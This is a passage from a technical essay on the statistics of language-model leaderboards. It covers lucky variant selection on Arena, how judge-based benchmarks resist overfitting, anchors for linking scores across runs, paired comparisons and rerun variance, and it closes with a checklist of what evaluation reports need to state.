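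Arena also argues that the gain fades as new votes arrive. If the rating pools $n_0$ votes from the private test with $n_1$ votes from after the release, the share of the lucky gain that remains is

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}.$$

After a private test with 3,000 votes, 60 per cent of the gain would remain once 2,000 new votes had arrived, and 10 per cent after 27,000. Arena is therefore right that the gain disappears, but it may last through the first weeks, when a new model gets the most attention. Under the rules LMArena adopted after the dispute, a score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mark the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough new votes, but companies may still test several variants.

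### Better, or better at winning votes

Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck, and Arena argues in its note that finding the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 6.3. The top-scoring variant will appear about 18 points above the average, of which 13 points are real and five are luck that new votes will remove.

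But those 13 points measure how well the variant wins votes on this particular site. In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly. More votes would not have corrected the original score, because voters did prefer the customized version. Under Arena's 2026 policy, a company that publishes a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes any model that turns out to differ.

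Arena sees no harm in optimising for votes in itself. According to The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That view is reasonable if the voters resemble the people who will use the model and ask similar questions. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, noting that one published sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

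Selecting the best-scoring of many variants is harder to monitor when a model is the judge. Anyone can run AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard privately, as often as they like, so nobody else knows how many variants a developer tried before publishing. New questions would remove the luck that came from the old ones, but not the judge's lasting preference for a particular variant. On MT-Bench, Anand's ceiling for a single current judge was about 0.80. If a developer's variants differed in the same way as Anand's systems, about a fifth of the best one's lead would disappear under a large panel of similar judges, even if the original test had used unlimited questions. Messing's design, with three judges and three wordings, halved the standard error, so a similar design would halve the gain from picking the luckiest of several equally good variants.

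### What each design resists

| Design | Contamination | Saturation | Deliberate optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with a model as judge | Weak, because the questions are public, though there is no answer key to leak | Weak, unless the evaluator replaces the baseline | Weak, because both the questions and the judge are known in advance |
| Models that question and grade one another | Good against leaks, but models often reuse old puzzles | Good, as long as the graders can follow the best answers | Moderate, because an answer must please several graders, though they share errors |
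| Games | Good if the starting positions vary | Good while the opponents improve, except in small games | Weak for a few announced games, better with many games and opponents |
| New questions with human votes | Good, apart from repeated questions | Good | Moderate, because developers can train on past questions and choose among variants |

No design is strong in the last column. Even *TreeEval*, whose exams nobody can repeat, relies on one fixed examiner and judge. The fourth step of the argument therefore does not hold in general, because a better result can also come from chance or from training on the judge, the opponents or the game.

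The natural defence against overfitting is to keep changing whatever developers might fit, by writing new questions, replacing the judge or adding games. Each change also makes new scores less comparable with old ones. If a model's win rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent after such a change, the new test may be harder, or overfitting may have inflated the old score. The evaluator cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

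Even a gradual change in the prompts can change a ranking when the set of models changes too. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, while the site retired many older models. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four hypothetical models and two kinds of task, one common in the first half of the contests and the other in the second. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four, although each model's ability at each task stayed the same. The withdrawn model's rating came almost entirely from the earlier tasks, and the other models' ratings still depended on their old results against it.

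## Comparing results from separate runs

An evaluation is repeatable if a rerun gives nearly the same scores. Scores from two runs are comparable if a gap between them means the same as an equal gap within one run. Two runs can each repeat perfectly and still use different scales, just as consistent Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different numbers for the same temperature.

For example, JudgeArena, the software that runs several tests with any judge, keeps AlpacaEval's questions and baseline answers, but by default the judge marks each answer out of ten instead of naming the better one. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with AlpacaEval's published leaderboard, although anyone with the records of a run can repeat it.

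Sharing a benchmark name is therefore not enough to make two results comparable. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Scores compare the models when both run inside the same software, but they compare whole systems when each model runs inside software tuned for it. The two kinds of score don't belong in one ranking.

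The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to always score answers with the same criteria and graders. But it allows them to prompt models differently if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.

### Ratings without a zero, win rates without an opponent

Elo predictions use only the differences between ratings, so every run needs a convention to fix its scale. Suppose an evaluator sets the average rating of ten models to 1000 in each run, and between runs replaces a model rated 700 with one that is 600 points stronger. The average strength rises by 60 points, so the other nine ratings each fall by 60, even though those models play as well as before. Fixing one model's rating at 1000 prevents this, but only if that model takes part in both runs.

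A win rate is meaningful only relative to a particular opponent. With the same judge, Qwen3.5-9B's win rate was 78 per cent on AlpacaEval but 50 per cent on Arena-Hard 2.0. The two tests use different baselines and different questions, so knowing the gap between the baselines would not be enough to fully reconcile the figures.

### Linking two runs through an anchor

An *anchor* is a model, judge or set of items that evaluators keep unchanged across runs to link their scales. Suppose model X scores 1250 and the anchor 1100 in one run, and the anchor scores 1160 in another. The anchor gained 60 points without changing, so X's rating on the second scale is

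$$1250 + (1160 - 1100) = 1310.$$

If model Y scored 1290 in the second run, X now appears to be 20 points better. But that comparison uses four ratings: X's, Y's and both of the anchor's. With independent standard errors of 20 points each, the error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2 + 20^2 + 20^2} = 40,$$

compared with $\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2} \approx 28$ if X and Y had been in the same run. The 95 per cent interval widens from 55 points either way to 78. Bringing the error back down to 28 would take about twice as many games in both runs.

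Using more anchors also reduces the error. Averaging the shifts of $k$ anchors gives an error of $20\sqrt{2 + 2/k}$, which is about 32 points with four anchors and 30 with ten. Setting a single anchor to 1000 in both runs does not remove its error, because every other rating then includes that error and has a standard error of 28. The gap between two such ratings from separate runs again has an error of 40.

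### When the link breaks

The calculation assumes that X would have shifted by the same 60 points as the anchor. Non-transitivity can make this false. In an earlier example, a model that beat one of nine otherwise equal opponents 90 per cent of the time came out about 28 points above the average. If the anchor meets such an opponent only in the second run, its rating there and every rating linked through it will be about 28 points too high, no matter how many games are played.

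A new judge can make the anchor an unreliable link between runs by favouring the anchor's style, which raises the anchor's rating but not X's. It can also stretch or compress the whole scale. Suppose one judge prefers X to the anchor 75 per cent of the time, a gap of 191 points. Another judge has the same preferences but effectively chooses at random in a quarter of cases. X then wins 69 per cent of comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 137 points. Adding a constant to the ratings cannot correct this change in scale, and detecting it takes at least two anchors of different strength.

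Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of a test from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and found signs that the newer version stretches the differences between models. The test estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Across the seven models with results on both versions, the fitted slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. The 95 per cent interval, 1.02 to 1.39, only just excludes a slope of 1, which would mean that every model's time horizon changed by the same factor. Costa calculates that seven models are enough to reliably detect a stretch of about 25 per cent, but that detecting a stretch of 10 per cent would take about 31.

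The slope between two sets of scores also depends on their units. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions. The slope was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 in log-odds, the scale Elo ratings are based on. Six models are too few to prove, from either slope, that the two tests measure the same ability.

Educational testers call a link *equating* only if scores on the two scales become interchangeable. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026), a protocol for comparing machine-labelled opinions across online platforms, aims only for the weaker relation, *linking*. It sets out a way to screen anchors:

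1. Before estimating the link, fix a threshold for how far an anchor may depart from it.
2. Estimate the link, remove the anchor that departs furthest if it exceeds the threshold, and repeat until none does.
3. Report every anchor removed, and how much the link changes when each remaining one is left out.
4. If the scales differ too much for a partial link, do not link them.

Suppose that five anchor models gain 55, 58, 61, 63 and 118 points between runs. The average shift is 71 points, but without the last model it is about 59. If the threshold for excluding an anchor isn't fixed in advance, an evaluator could pick whichever anchors give the result they prefer.

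When a benchmark has a new version, Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend testing the same anchors on the old and new versions, with the same tasks where possible. If the anchors' scores shift about equally and their order stays stable, the maintainers can publish the versions as a linked series. Otherwise they should keep the results separate. Costa's figures suggest that a handful of anchors can rule out only large differences.

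### Choosing anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the baseline, which they call the "anchor", for Arena-Hard 2.0. The best and worst models made poor baselines, and the choice of baseline affected results about as much as the choice of judge.

The estimate of an Elo gap between two models is less precise when one of them wins almost every comparison. For a win rate $p$ over $n$ items, the standard error of the gap is about $174/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With 750 items, this is 13 points at a win rate of 50 per cent, 29 at 95 per cent and 64 at 99 per cent. Anchors that link two runs should therefore be close in strength to some of the models they play. But only anchors far apart in strength can reveal whether one run's scale is stretched relative to the other's, so Costa recommends a panel of anchors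 that spans the range of scores and several model families.

Items can also be anchors. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a reusable set of items whose difficulty it estimated using a panel of reference models. It uses the Rasch model, which has the same curve as Bradley-Terry but treats the item as the opponent. The method can then place new items on the same scale. If a new model is much stronger or weaker than the panel, the fixed set may have too few items near its level, so the method generates more there.

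*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the models themselves as anchors. It divides large benchmarks into parts, estimates item difficulty separately in each, and links the parts through the models that answered all of them. This is practical because models can answer thousands of questions, which students can rarely do.

Contamination would inflate new models' scores on the items meant to hold the scale steady. A stored copy of an open model avoids this problem, and it cannot change or disappear, unlike a model that only a company can run. Like an old baseline, it becomes less useful as the field improves, so evaluators need to add stronger anchors while the old ones still overlap with them.

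### Paired designs

In a *paired design*, two models face the same items with the same judge and instructions, or play a game from the same seats with the same deals, so their results can be compared without a link. Kovuru and Jannu do this with computer-using agents, giving both the same instructions, files, tools and time limits and starting them at the same time.

Pairing works because noise that both models share, such as a hard item or a strict judge, cancels out of the gap. For two average scores $A$ and $B$,

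$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

The covariance between two models' scores is positive when the models tend to do well on the same items. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and their correlation is 0.5, their difference has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 if the analysis ignores the pairing. Miller gives the reduction in variance as a third in an example with a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.

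Sharing a judge can matter more than sharing items. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the gap between two models has a standard error of 0.25 points if one judge marks both. If a different judge marks each model and the judges' leniency has a variance of 0.20, the standard error rises to $\sqrt{2(0.0312 + 0.20)} \approx 0.68$ points, even with the same items.

Besides pairing, Miller recommended other methods from the statistics of experiments, such as treating related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering gave a standard error about three times as large as the ordinary formula did. Another recommendation was to check in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest. Miller advised against lowering the evaluated model's temperature just to reduce noise, since that can change the model's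 score.

Later work has built on this advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang reporting that paired analysis could be several times more powerful. The paper also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A clear difference between them means that something other than the model has changed or that the error bars are too narrow. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, and notes that the library's statistical routines are all decades old.

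Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) cover this more fully in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST, the US standards institute. They separate *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all questions of that kind, as NIST's *New Report* explains. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Repeating a run with the same questions can confirm a difference in benchmark accuracy, while a run with new questions tests for a difference in generalized accuracy.

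Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates the ability of 22 language models and the difficulty of the questions. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. NIST asks evaluators to disclose such assumptions, because two evaluators can calculate different intervals from the same answers.

A paired comparison still applies only to the conditions that both models shared. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of five cooperating agents with a simpler system over repeated runs, using the same questions about Korean policy reports. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system scored 0.060 higher for correctness when the judge also saw records of how each answer was produced, 0.010 lower when the judge saw only the answers, and 0.118 lower with a different underlying language model.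 The interval for the first difference runs from −0.080 to 0.200, so these changes of sign may be due to chance. The five-agent system's lead in completeness was clearer, at 0.226 with an interval from 0.115 to 0.344, and human raters agreed with it.

### JudgeArena's records and its error of 54 points

To make judging repeatable, JudgeArena saves the exact command, settings, software versions and individual verdicts for each run. It also saves a *hash* of the judge's instructions and of the list of questions. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, so two evaluators can compare codes to check that they used the same instructions.

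These records cannot prevent scores from varying between reruns or stop a company from changing the judge. Lushtaku and colleagues also warn that results from different versions of JudgeArena will probably not be comparable. They advise evaluators to rerun all the models instead of copying old scores from a table, unless the software versions match exactly.

The software can also estimate where a model would stand on Chatbot Arena. To test this, Lushtaku and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B judge 2,000 contests among 20 models in place of human voters. The resulting Elo ratings differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. A model rated 54 points above another is expected to win 58 per cent of their contests, so an error of that size can easily reverse the order of two neighbours on a leaderboard. Some of the error is sampling noise, since each model took part in only about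 200 contests, and a rating from 200 evenly matched contests has a standard error of about 25 points.

The estimates are more useful for placing models roughly. Eight small open models had ratings from 357 to 1103, a range far larger than the error. But two of them, Olmo-3-7B-Think at 886 and Olmo-3-7B at 854, had overlapping intervals.

JudgeArena also includes contests from several public collections of human votes. Only one model appears in all of them, so Lushtaku and colleagues use it as the anchor for their ratings. This gives the collections a common zero, but a single anchor cannot show whether a rating gap of a given size means the same thing in each collection. The voters also differ, since one collection comes from a French government site and has a much larger share of French prompts.

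### A contest rating that moved by 349 points

Researchers sometimes rate models on a scale designed for people. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, rates its contestants with a form of Elo. A researcher can work out where a model would have finished in a past contest, then find the rating that would predict that place. The human contestants' ratings fix the scale, so it does not shift when the set of models changes.

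Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, found large changes in ratings between runs. They ran five models three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in one run, 1503 in the next and 1483 in the last, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's average varied by only 29 points.

Such changes can reverse a comparison. DeepSeek v3.1's average in the third run was 1580, which was 97 points above MiniMax-M2's in the same run but 252 points below MiniMax-M2's in the first. The contests were the same each time, so the variation came from the models' own attempts, and pairing cannot cancel it. In one hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points, enough to move an average over eight contests by 169 points.

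These figures describe rankings among human contestants, where solving one more problem can move a model past many people. They do not measure how much ratings from games between language models would vary.

The evaluator's choices also changed the ratings. Codeforces penalises wrong submissions that come before a correct one, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues had each model write several solutions to every problem. Submitting the correct solution first instead of last changed one model's rating in a contest by 394 points. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in one division of contests and 948 in another. DeepSeek reported a rating of 2,029 for one version of its R1 model and later reported 1,530 for the same version. Nobody can tell what caused the difference without the details of both evaluations.

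### What a report must state

Few published results include enough detail for a fair comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from many kinds of benchmark. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5 per cent of model, benchmark and metric combinations. For 98.2 per cent of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases.

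The checklist below covers what another evaluator needs. Its rough cost estimates assume ten models answering 750 questions, with each answer judged in both orders, which takes 15,000 verdicts. They use JudgeArena's prices for open judges, which range from $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts. Games cost more because an anchor has to play again instead of reusing stored answers.

| What to state | Why another run needs it | Rough cost |
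|---|---|---|
| What the score is meant to measure, including whether it covers only these items and judges | Two runs may answer different questions under the same name | Minutes of writing |
| Exact versions of the evaluated models, with their prompts, settings and supporting software | A change in any of these can look like a change in ability | Minutes, if the software records them |
| The items, or a hash of them if they are secret, and the starting positions in games | Shared difficulty cancels only if the items match | Almost nothing |
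| The judge's exact version, instructions, scale, settings and order of answers | A stricter judge shifts the scores, and a noisier one compresses the gaps | Almost nothing |
| The baseline or opponent pool, with the number of games and the seats for each pair | Win rates and ratings depend on the opponents | Almost nothing |
| The rating method, how it fixes the scale, and how it counts ties and forfeits | The same results can produce different ratings | Minutes of writing |
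| Every answer and verdict, item by item | Others can pair the results, recalculate the ratings and have a new judge mark the old answers | Under 100 megabytes of storage for the verdicts |
| Results for about five anchors of different strength | They show whether the scale has shifted or stretched | $2 to $31 for judging stored answers |
| Five runs of the judge in all, as Ayyagari recommends | They show how much of a difference is rerun noise | $15 to $250 for the four extra runs |
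| Fresh answers or games from each model in at least one more run | Rejudging old answers misses variation in the models themselves | About the cost of the original run |
| Standard errors for the gaps between models, with related items clustered | Readers can tell a real gap from chance | An hour or two with existing software |
| Human verdicts on about 100 answers | A later evaluator can check a new judge against the same reference | About eight hours at five minutes each |
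| The number of model variants tested privately | The best of many variants is partly lucky | Almost nothing, though developers may be reluctant |
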